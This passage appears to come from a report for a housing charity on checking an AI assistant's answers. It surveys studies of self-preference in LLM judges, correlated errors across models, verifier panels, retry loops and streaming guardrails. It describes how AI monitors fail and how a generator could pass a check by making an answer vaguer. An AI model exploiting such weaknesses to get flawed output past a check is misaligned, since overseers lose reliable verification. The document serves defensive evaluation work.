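A model's preference for its own answer is reasonable if that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts an independent estimate of an answer's quality from the judge's score and counts only the excess as bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this kind of correction is not enough. A judge that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to tell good answers from bad ones, so it will sometimes pick its own bad answer by chance.

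Researchers tested whether a judge model favours its own answers. They collected cases in which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and measured the probability that the judge would vote for its own answer. They then replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model and measured again. On a set of academic questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 43%. Only the difference of 19 percentage points counts as favouritism.

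Across 37,448 comparisons, only about a tenth of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. GPT-4 even judged its own poor news summaries more harshly than equally poor ones from other models. Most of the judge models date from 2024 or earlier, but the method would work on any model.

Telling a model who wrote an answer can itself bias how the model judges it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when the judge didn't know who had made a choice. Labelling a choice as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found a similar effect, which persisted in reasoning models and was stronger for incorrect code than for correct code. The charity's prompt should therefore say "this draft", not "your answer".

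An output check usually judges one draft on its own, so the relevant bias is a model being too lenient with its own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as checkers, using only wrong answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models', even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were. Hiding which model wrote the answer may not solve this, because a model that answers wrongly for lack of some medical knowledge will still lack that knowledge when it checks.

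### Reasons to use the same model

Using the same model as the checker still has practical advantages. Tenants' messages contain names, addresses and details of their finances, and checking answers with the same model avoids sharing them with another company. The generator may also be the most capable model the charity can afford, and a weaker one might not follow a detailed rubric. NVIDIA warns that its prompted checks depend heavily on how well the model follows instructions.

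Judging an answer can also be easier than producing one, just as a person may recognise a name they can't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to accept the right cure and reject a wrong one before they could name the cure. They also kept this ability better than the ability to name the cure when the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts.

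The researchers found the same gap when they asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For events with very little coverage, the models could neither state the number nor recognise it. With somewhat more coverage, they could often recognise a number they couldn't state, and with plenty of coverage they could do both.

However, the researchers supplied the wrong answers in these tests, and a model has more trouble spotting its own errors. Gemma was better at telling true answers from false ones when Kumaran and colleagues supplied the false answers than when it judged its own, even when the supplied answers were highly plausible.

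A model may also fail to catch outdated facts when it checks its own answers. When Davidson and colleagues trained their models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models gave the new answer but often still accepted both as correct. The new training texts never stated that the old answer had become false, and real documents often don't either. If the deadline for tenants changed from six months to three, a model might correctly write "three months" when asked and still approve a draft that gives the old deadline.

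The verifier can avoid this problem by comparing the answer with the guidance passage instead of relying on memory. The charity's prompt should use the question "Does the guidance give tenants six months to apply?" rather than "Do tenants have six months to apply?"

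## Using a different model as the verifier

A model from another company may catch a wrong deadline that the generator keeps approving, but only if it is good enough to recognise the mistake and doesn't tend to make the same one. A weak model may not notice that "six months" is wrong, and a strong one may have learned the same wrong figure from the same web pages.

### How much a verifier improves the answers

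Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-checks with checks by other models, using 37 open models and nine sets of problems. They sorted the models into families, which are groups of related models such as Meta's Llama 3. Each verifier saw a problem and an answer, reasoned step by step and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers measured what they call verifier gain:

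verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all the generator's answers that are right.

Suppose a generator gets 70 of 100 answers right, and the verifier rejects 60% of the wrong answers (its catch rate) and 10% of the right ones (its false alarm rate). It then accepts 63 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 84% of the accepted answers are right (63 of 75), a gain of 14 percentage points.

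The verifier also rejects 25 answers, 7 of them right. The formula leaves these out because Lu and colleagues assume that the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. They tested this with 144 pairings of 12 models, and the formula predicted the actual improvement well, especially when the generator had up to ten attempts. If a wrapper simply blocked the rejected answers, 84% of the delivered answers would still be right, but a quarter of users would get no answer.

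A verifier helps less when the generator is already good. About 97% of the charity's answers are sound, and with the same verifier 98.6% of accepted answers would be sound, a gain of 1.6 points.

In the experiments, gains from verification were largest when the generator and verifier came from different model families, smaller when they came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving the problems did not gain more from checking their own work, because they also accepted more of their own wrong answers. Being told that an answer was their own can't explain this leniency, because the prompt described every answer as a student's. Across families, verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled theirs.

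Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a self-check because they already check themselves while answering. They searched the models' answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's models. The rate was 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, which gained more from self-checks. These phrases don't show whether the model found a real mistake, so they are only indirect evidence for the explanation.

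At least for the strongest models, part of the gap between self-checks and cross-family checks comes from the number of wrong answers available to correct. Few of a strong model's own answers are wrong, while many of the generators it checks from other families are weaker and have more room to improve. A charity that already rents a strong generator should therefore expect a smaller gain from cross-family checking than the averages suggest.

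Gains were also larger for maths and logic than for factual recall. Anyone can check a completed sudoku by following the rules, but checking a deadline from memory takes the same knowledge as stating it. A second model that doesn't know the deadline is little help unless the wrapper sends it the guidance passage.

### Wrong answers that two models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. One dataset contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the wrong options would match a third of the time. In a larger dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the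 time, compared with 13% expected from random picks.

For example, a verifier might answer each question itself and approve the generator's answer if the two match. Suppose the generator got 100 questions wrong and the verifier would get 50 of those wrong too. If the models agreed on 60% of those 50, the verifier would approve about 30 wrong answers, compared with about 17 if agreement were random. It would therefore catch 70% of the generator's errors instead of 83%. It would correctly flag the generator's answers to the other 20 questions that both models get wrong, even though its own answers would also be wrong.

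The assumption of 50 matters as much as the 60%. A verifier that gets 20% of all questions wrong would fail on only 20 of these 100 if its errors were independent of the generator's. It will usually fail on more, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no published connection between the two models. Using one to check the other would have provided almost no independent check.

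Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. Even unrelated models would therefore match more than a third of the time, so the 60% is weaker evidence of how alike the models are. The wrapper still approves a wrong answer when both models choose it, whatever the reason.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. To show this they had to correct for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. The correction is

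similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave each option.

They also found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%, so the judge had ranked the two models in the wrong order and overestimated both.

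Among newer models too, switching to a different family reduces the correlation between errors only slightly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of mostly easy questions, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

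Checking one model's answer against another model's memory may work especially badly for local law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The tenant's question is also about one country's law, so two models could easily get the deadline wrong in the same way.

### Whether ability or difference matters more

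If two models judge the same false claim, how often do they both accept it? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the answer into two parts. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their mistakes. Then

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Unrelated errors would produce the product p₁p₂, and the rest comes from correlation. The table uses invented error rates with two correlations the researchers measured, 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The generator accepts 20% of false claims in every row.

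| Verifier | Verifier accepts | Correlation | Both accept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same family, equally good | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally good | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, half the error rate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

In this example, halving the verifier's error rate helps about twice as much as changing its family.

The real differences between families were even smaller. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, mostly by training simple classifiers to read each verdict from the model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With the other type, the rate was slightly higher for models from different families. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the charity would learn much more from testing a particular pair than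 from knowing who made the models.

Their paper also offers a test for shared errors that needs no answer key. The charity could ask each model separately whether it's true that a tenant can apply five months after moving out, and whether it's true that a tenant can't. One of these claims must be false, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those verdicts are consistent. On four datasets, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes too often, the test found between 30% and 78% of the errors the models shared in their yes-or-no verdicts.

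In one robotics experiment, the verifier's ability mattered more than whether it came from a different company than the generator. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate instructions for laboratory tests into a form that a robot could use. One of three verifiers checked each translation and could send it back with comments. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the verifier, accuracy rose for all seven generators, and for GPT-4.1-mini it rose from about 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.8. With GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick as the verifier, accuracy hardly changed, even when the generator came from a different company, because both approved too many bad translations. None of the generators was a Claude model, so the experiment can't show whether Sonnet would reject its own bad translations as reliably.

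In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that strong generators' mistakes were harder to detect than weak ones'. When the generator was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Upgrading the charity's generator could therefore lower the verifier's catch rate as well as its precision, which falls when there are fewer faults to find. Verifiers were also more likely to reject correct answers when the problem was difficult, so false alarms may be concentrated among the tenants with the most complicated cases.

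*Hard2Verify* (2025) is more optimistic, suggesting that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the generator. Three models wrote solutions to difficult maths problems and then checked their own steps. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. However, a verifier that approved every step would judge exactly as many steps correctly as the generator had written correctly, so the result shows only that the models did better than that.

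### A second model or a second look

An owner who can pay for two reviews could have the generator's own model do both, or have a different model do one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options on 30 pieces of work in Korean, made up of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written them, and each contained five planted errors, for a total of 150. The outside reviewers were GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

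| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---:|
| Claude twice, in separate sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than the two Claude reviews did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But it led two GPT-5.4 reviews by only about 4 points (95% interval −2 to 10) on the 145 errors where Song could compare them. The mixed pair may therefore have beaten two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 is better at reviewing this material, rather than because it is a different model.

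The reviewers found partly different errors. Of the 85 errors found by the mixed pair, both models found 35. However, two sessions of the same model also differ. On average, two Claude sessions both found 52% of the errors that either found, compared with 46% for a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session.

Using a different but weak model as the reviewer didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 24% to 27%, depending on what Song showed it, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a new session. Models other than Claude did better than Claude at reviewing the tutorials and generally worse at reviewing the code, though Song did not test whether those differences could be due to chance. The charity's answers are more like the tutorials.

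Outside reviewers can also make mistakes that the generator's own model wouldn't. Song's software attributed about 9% of the reviewers' false alarms to gaps in their knowledge, and most of those were claims that a real tool or feature did not exist. Similarly, a verifier with older training data might reject a sound answer about a dispute service that opened last year.

The study has serious data problems, most of which Song reports openly:

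- The saved same-model reviews contain no raw model output, so nobody can check them. Song discarded one set of self-reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files.
- Software decided whether a review had found a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. A finding could count just for pointing to the right line.
- In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English. The software compared keywords with a Korean answer key, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.
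- GPT-5.4 ran inside a program that could read files, and Song has no record of which folder it was in. None of its findings mentions the answer key, but that doesn't rule out access.
- Results varied a lot between runs. Claude found 56 errors in its first run, 37 in its second and 29 in its third.

Depending on the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Both headline figures are at the top of their ranges, though the gap between the ranges is consistent. Song also reanalysed another project's data, where mixing models caught only half a percentage point more of the faulty answers, with an interval that included zero. The 14-point gain is a reason for the charity to try a mixed pair on its own answers, but it is a poor basis for predicting the result the charity would get.

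### What the verifier should see

In a fresh-context review, the verifier works in a new session without seeing the conversation that produced the answer, to keep that conversation from influencing its judgment. Suppose the tenant wrote, "My friend says I have six months, which is a relief." The generator may have gone along with this, and a verifier that reads the same message might do so too.

The direct evidence for fresh-context review is thin. In Song's data, Claude had an F1 of 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be chance. The reviewer in the new session also didn't see the original request, so the comparison changed two things at once. The result was clearer when Claude had already reviewed the work once in the original conversation and was asked to look again. Its F1 was then 21.7%, and only this arrangement did significantly worse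 than a fresh review. If a wrapper needs another review, it should make a new call instead of adding "check again" to the old one.

Song also tried hiding the original request from the outside reviewers. F1 rose by about 3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and didn't change for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for significance, and Flash's gain shrank to about 1 point when failed calls counted as zero.

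The verifier still needs the question to check relevance, and checking the deadline may require the fact that the tenant moved out five months ago. The wrapper could extract such facts and send them to the verifier with the guidance and the draft, leaving out the friend's opinion and the rest of the chat. It should also leave out the generator's reasoning, because a persuasive argument for a wrong deadline could mislead the verifier too. If there are several verifiers, none should see another's verdict. Song describes an earlier pilot in which later reviewers could see earlier conclusions and only agreed with them.

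Two models given the same passage can also make the same error. If the wrapper's search has retrieved a page about the wrong scheme, one with a six-month limit, the generator will write "six months" and the verifier will find that the source supports it. Using a verifier from another company won't prevent this correlated error, because the wrapper caused it. The wrapper could run a separate search for the verifier, using the claims in the draft instead of the tenant's question. That may find the right page, and if the two searches return pages with different deadlines, an adviser should look at the answer.

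### Measuring the second model's surprise

A second model can also be useful without giving a verdict. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had the verifier read the generator's answer and recorded how probable it rated each token. If p is the probability of a token, given the question and the answer up to that point, and T is the number of tokens, the score is

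cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln p).

A high score means that the verifier assigns low probabilities to the words in the answer. Suppose it gives "six" a probability of 0.02 and "months" 0.9. The perplexity of "six months" is about 7.5. If it gives "three" a probability of 0.7 and "months" is still 0.9, the perplexity of "three months" is about 1.3.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a measure of the generator's own uncertainty. With OLMo as the generator and Qwen as the verifier, both 7-billion-parameter models, the figures were 0.90 and 0.50, so the verifier's score separated right answers from wrong ones very well, while the generator's uncertainty did no better than chance. On these questions, a verifier didn't need to be more capable than the generator.

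The advantage was less reliable on trivia questions. When Qwen 7B checked answers from Llama 3 8B, Qwen's perplexity had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.89 for Llama's own perplexity. All the models in the study were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

A single error would also change the perplexity less in a long answer. If the verifier gives every token in a 100-token answer a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. Changing one of those probabilities to 0.02 raises the perplexity only to 1.30, so the wrong deadline would be hard to detect. The charity would have to score each claim separately. It would also need a verifier that reports probabilities for text it didn't write, which is easiest with an open model running on the charity's own computers.

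### Panels of verifiers

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether several outside models are better than one, using nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither, which is also the central step in checking a claim against a source. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

To work out how many independent opinions the panel was worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors, then

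effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. On two other sets of texts, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so a panel should do better on a clear question such as the tenant's deadline. Its judges could still share mistakes, though.

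Other studies also found little or no benefit from combining models. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* (2026) was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody can tell which model is right without already knowing the answer.

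Sometimes all the models are wrong. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems. A vote can't choose a correct answer that none of the models gave. But an output check only needs to flag a possible error, and a vote can still do that if the models give different wrong answers.

Agreement among the models also doesn't prove that the panel works. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models classify students' difficulties in maths tutoring. The models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.76 to 0.78) but only moderately with the human consensus (0.52 to 0.60). *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also found that agreement predicted correctness only weakly, and that the most consistent frontier model was overconfident without being more accurate.

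When an owner has no labelled examples to show which single judge is best, a panel is still safer than picking a judge at random. Choosing dissimilar models can also help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well two models' responses to the same prompts compressed together. Compression software stores repeated patterns once, so responses with similar patterns take up less space together than unrelated ones. After adjusting for length and the characters used, they chose groups of five dissimilar models. Majority votes by these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than votes by equally capable groups chosen at random. The measure needs only ordinary responses, not an answer key, but a vote still means paying for five models.

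Verifiers don't have to vote, and the rule for combining their verdicts can matter more than their number. Suppose two verifiers each have a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%:

| Rule | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flag if either verifier objects | 70% to 100% | 5% to 10% |
| Flag only if both object | 40% to 70% | 0% to 5% |

Where the results fall within these ranges depends on how much the verifiers' errors overlap. The first rule works best when the two verifiers miss different faults but raise the same false alarms. Song's 56.7% counts every error that either reviewer found, so it leaves out the extra false alarms. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised it to only 58.0%.

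### The burdens of a second supplier

A cross-model check usually means sending tenants' messages to another company. The charity has to find out how long that company keeps the messages and who can read them, and cover this in its contract and in what it tells tenants. It can reduce the problem by sending less. Checking a deadline requires the guidance, the draft and perhaps a date, but not the tenant's name or address. Running an open model on the charity's own computers would avoid the second company, but the charity would have to maintain the model. Services such as OpenRouter, which Chen used, offer models from many providers through one account. This reduces paperwork but adds another company that handles the messages.

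Outages become more common when every answer depends on two suppliers. If each is available 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, both are available at the same time only 99.0% of the time, which doubles the downtime. Individual calls also fail. In Song's study, 14 of the 540 calls to outside models crashed, timed out or returned something the software couldn't read. At that rate, about 260 of the charity's 10,000 answers would have no verdict. Eight of the 14 failures came from one arrangement of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accounted for only 90 of the calls.

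Song's software had at first scored those failed calls as reviews that found no errors. The same bug in a wrapper would be dangerous, because every answer would pass while the verifier was down. The wrapper should record a failed call as a missing verdict, and it can then run the check on the generator's own model. This check is weaker, but it doesn't depend on the second supplier.

Version changes are harder to notice. Song recorded which models the software had requested but not which versions the suppliers ran, so nobody can be sure which versions were tested. A wrapper that stores only a model's name has the same problem. The hosted model whose false alarm rate rose during the *HALLMARK* tests kept the same name throughout.

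With two suppliers, a change to either model can weaken the check, because a new generator may make mistakes that the verifier shares and a new verifier may be more lenient than the old one. The charity should therefore keep a set of its own past answers, both sound and faulty, and run the verifier on them whenever the verifier changes. When the generator changes, advisers would also have to find and label some of the new model's mistakes, because the past answers contain only the old model's. A small evidence checker on the charity's own server would avoid much of this work for claims that the guidance covers, since the charity would decide when to update it.

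## Acting on the result: blocking, rewriting, delay and cost

When a check flags the tenant's draft, the wrapper still has to decide what the tenant receives. Netresearch's *Guardrail pipeline for provider responses* (2026), a design for the website system TYPO3, allows five outcomes: deliver the answer, redact part of it, try again, wait for a person's approval, or refuse. A wrapper can also deliver the answer with a warning, or annotate a doubtful passage with a link to its source. For the four faults in the tenant's draft, the charity might choose these:

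| Fault | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline | Rewrite from the guidance and check again, then pass to an adviser if it still fails | The tenant can't see which detail is wrong. |
| Copied newspaper paragraph | Rewrite, as BloomScrub does, or replace with a link | The tenant needs the information, not the wording. |
| Claim about tenants on benefits | Delete the sentence | A warning next to an insult doesn't remove it. |
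| Mortgage advice | Delete the paragraph, or deliver it and log the fault | Blocking would do more harm than the digression. |

Blocking the whole draft would stop all four faults, but the tenant would also lose the correct advice about the dispute service. Blocking makes sense when the draft has nothing worth saving or the check can't locate the fault. The fixed message should then link to the guidance and give the advice line's number.

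Software needs the position of a passage to redact it. Umbraco, a content management system, lets owners set a rule to block, redact or warn, but redaction works only with text-matching rules because its model-based judges don't report positions. If an owner sets a model-based rule to redact, the software treats it as "warn". The user then receives the answer unchanged and never sees the warning, which goes into a log.

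A warning that reaches the tenant should be specific, such as "Check the deadline on this page before you apply." If the warning is only "This answer may be inaccurate," the tenant doesn't know what to doubt.

An adviser can correct the verifier's mistakes as well as the generator's, but that takes time. Reading the 628 answers that the charity's check flags would take about 52 hours at five minutes each, or 13 minutes for each real fault. A tenant who writes on a Friday night might also have to wait until Monday.

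### Trying again until the verifier accepts

To regenerate an answer, the wrapper requests a new draft each time the verifier rejects one, and delivers the first that passes. This needs no adviser, but each new draft adds to the risk that the verifier will miss a wrong answer.

Suppose the tenant asks a hard question that the generator gets wrong 90% of the time, and the verifier has the same error rates as before. Each attempt has an 18% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes (0.9 × 0.2) and a 9.6% chance of producing a right answer that passes (0.1 × 0.96). Otherwise the verifier rejects the draft.

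| Attempts allowed | Right answer delivered | Wrong answer delivered | Fixed message |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9.6% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 31.0% | 52.4% |
| 5 | 27.9% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| No limit | 34.8% | 65.2% | 0% |

About 65% of the delivered answers are wrong in every row, so extra attempts mostly replace fixed messages with wrong answers. The effect is small on easy questions because few drafts are faulty. An average such as verifier gain can hide the problem by mixing easy questions with hard ones.

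Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in programming. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each task in a standard set, used the set's own tests as the verifier, and ran much more thorough tests on the solutions that passed. Weaker models' solutions failed the thorough tests more often, and some models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. With a penalty for each buggy solution, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free, and could be zero for a weak model with a high penalty. The models are old and people wrote the tests, but the arithmetic applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts a wrong answer.

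The charity could tell the generator what was wrong and let it try once more, then send the question to an adviser if that draft also fails. Repeated rejections suggest that the question is hard, and a pass is the weakest evidence of a good answer when the question is hard. Naming the fault also carries a risk, because the generator may replace "six months" with "apply in good time". The new draft would pass a check for wrong deadlines without telling the tenant the deadline, so it needs to go through every check again, including the one for relevance.

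### Choosing the threshold

The charity can set its threshold by comparing the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Let p be the probability that an answer is faulty, a the cost of blocking a sound answer and b the cost of delivering a faulty one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and delivering has an expected cost of p × b. Blocking is cheaper when p × b > (1 − p) × a, which rearranges to

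p > a / (a + b).

If a missed fault does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for blocking is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the charity should block even an answer that is 95% likely to be right. A tenant who gets a fixed message instead can still telephone, but one who trusts a wrong deadline may lose £900.

The charity can use the same weighting, in which a missed fault counts as much as 20 blocked sound answers, to choose between the two settings of its check. The strict setting blocks 388 sound answers and misses 60 faults, for a total of 388 + 60 × 20 = 1,588. The lenient setting blocks 97 and misses 120, for a total of 2,497. With no check, all 300 faults would get through, for a total of 6,000. If the two mistakes counted equally, the totals would be 448 for the strict setting, 217 for the lenient one and 300 for no check, so the strict setting would be worse than no check.

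A warning is less disruptive than a block but also less effective. Suppose delivering a bad answer unmarked causes a loss of 20, blocking a good answer causes a loss of 1, and adding a warning to a good answer causes a loss of 0.2. Suppose also that a warning on a bad answer prevents half the harm. If p is the probability that the answer is bad, the system minimizes expected loss by delivering the answer unmarked when p is below about 2%, adding a warning when p is between about 2% and 7%, and blocking the answer when p is higher.

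These rules need a true probability, and most scores aren't one. For example, a grounding score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 30% of answers with that score are faulty. The charity can have advisers label a few hundred answers, then calculate the percentage that are faulty in each range of scores. If 5% of the answers scoring around 0.8 are faulty, its threshold should be near 0.8.

False alarms also add up over several checks, as they do over the claims in one answer. If four independent checks each wrongly stop 2% of sound answers, together they stop

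1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8%.

That is about 753 of the charity's 9,700 sound answers, compared with 194 for a single check. The total would be lower if the checks tended to flag the same answers. To keep the combined false alarm rate at 2%, each independent check would need a rate of about 0.5%. It is probably easier to let only the deadline and bias checks block answers, and have the other two delete passages or write to a log.

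### What a second call costs

Model providers charge by the token, and output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. Suppose an output token costs five times as much as an input token. If the generator reads 3,000 tokens of instructions, guidance and conversation and writes a 400-token answer, the answer costs as much as 3,000 + 5 × 400 = 5,000 input tokens.

A verifier that receives the same material plus the draft reads 3,400 tokens. If it writes a 50-token verdict at the same prices, it costs as much as 3,400 + 5 × 50 = 3,650 input tokens, which adds 73% to the bill.

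| Verifier | Tokens read | Tokens written | Added cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same price, short verdict | 3,400 | 50 | 73% |
| A tenth of the price, short verdict | 3,400 | 50 | 7% |
| Same price, reasons for 1,000 tokens first | 3,400 | 1,050 | 173% |
| Same price, short verdict, less to read | 1,200 | 50 | 29% |

Most of the 73% is the cost of rereading, so sending only the relevant passage, the question and the draft saves more than shortening the verdict. Reasoning before the verdict can cost more than the original answer, and it adds delay. At 50 tokens a second, a 50-token verdict takes one second, but adding 1,000 tokens of reasoning raises that to 21 seconds.

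Retries add less to the cost than the routine checks do. If the wrapper regenerates and rechecks each of the 628 flagged answers once, at the same prices, the average cost rises by another 11%.

### Holding the answer, releasing it in pieces or taking it back

Streaming makes an assistant feel faster, but it leaves less time for checks. The safest option is to hold the whole answer until every check has finished. NVIDIA's toolkit does this by default, as does the software described in OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*. The wrapper can also release each piece of the answer once it passes, or show everything immediately and retract it if a check fails.

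*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the delay for a 160-token answer with 16 sentences and a check that takes 36 milliseconds. The table combines its figures with an assumed writing speed of 50 tokens a second.

| Arrangement | First sentence visible | Answer complete |
|---|---:|---:|
| No check | 0.20 s | 3.20 s |
| Hold the whole answer, check once | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
| Stop writing while checking each sentence | 0.24 s | 3.78 s |
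| Check each sentence while writing the next | 0.24 s | 3.24 s |

Checking one sentence while the generator writes the next is the best of these, provided that each check finishes before the next sentence does. Fast classifiers can keep up. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measured checks that took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for a small generator. A prompted verifier that takes a second or more would fall behind.

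Checking 16 times also gives a check 16 chances to raise a false alarm. SentGuard, which Yu and colleagues trained on partial answers, caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. WildGuard, an older safety classifier, was almost as good on complete answers, with an average F1 of 88.3% against SentGuard's 88.7%. But when WildGuard read answers sentence by sentence on the researchers' test set, it flagged 45% of the safe ones. SentGuard had an advantage on that test because its training data came from the same collection. Still, an owner who turns on streaming should measure the check's false alarm rate again.

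According to NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, checking an answer in pieces of 128 tokens reduces the delay but can miss a fault that runs from one piece into the next, while pieces of 200 to 256 tokens give a hallucination check more context. By default, NVIDIA's toolkit also carries over 50 tokens from the previous piece. That is about 200 characters of English, which is enough to find a 50-character quote across a boundary but not to notice that the last paragraph contradicts the first.

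Azure offers both checking in pieces and retraction. By default, it collects a piece of the answer, checks it and releases it if it passes. The owner can allow retraction instead by switching on the asynchronous filter, which adds no delay. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the filter's signal arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, and the stream then stops. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the signal covers 991 characters. The wrapper has to remove the text from the screen. The owner may lose copyright cover for that text, and Microsoft charges for the tokens generated before the stop.

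Bedrock has similar modes. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a synchronous default, which holds each piece of the response until the scan finishes, and an asynchronous mode, which can't mask sensitive details.

Retraction is a poor choice for the charity. A 400-token answer has roughly 2,000 characters, so half of it could appear after the wrong deadline and before the signal. A tenant who reads "six months" and closes the page before the signal arrives won't see the correction.

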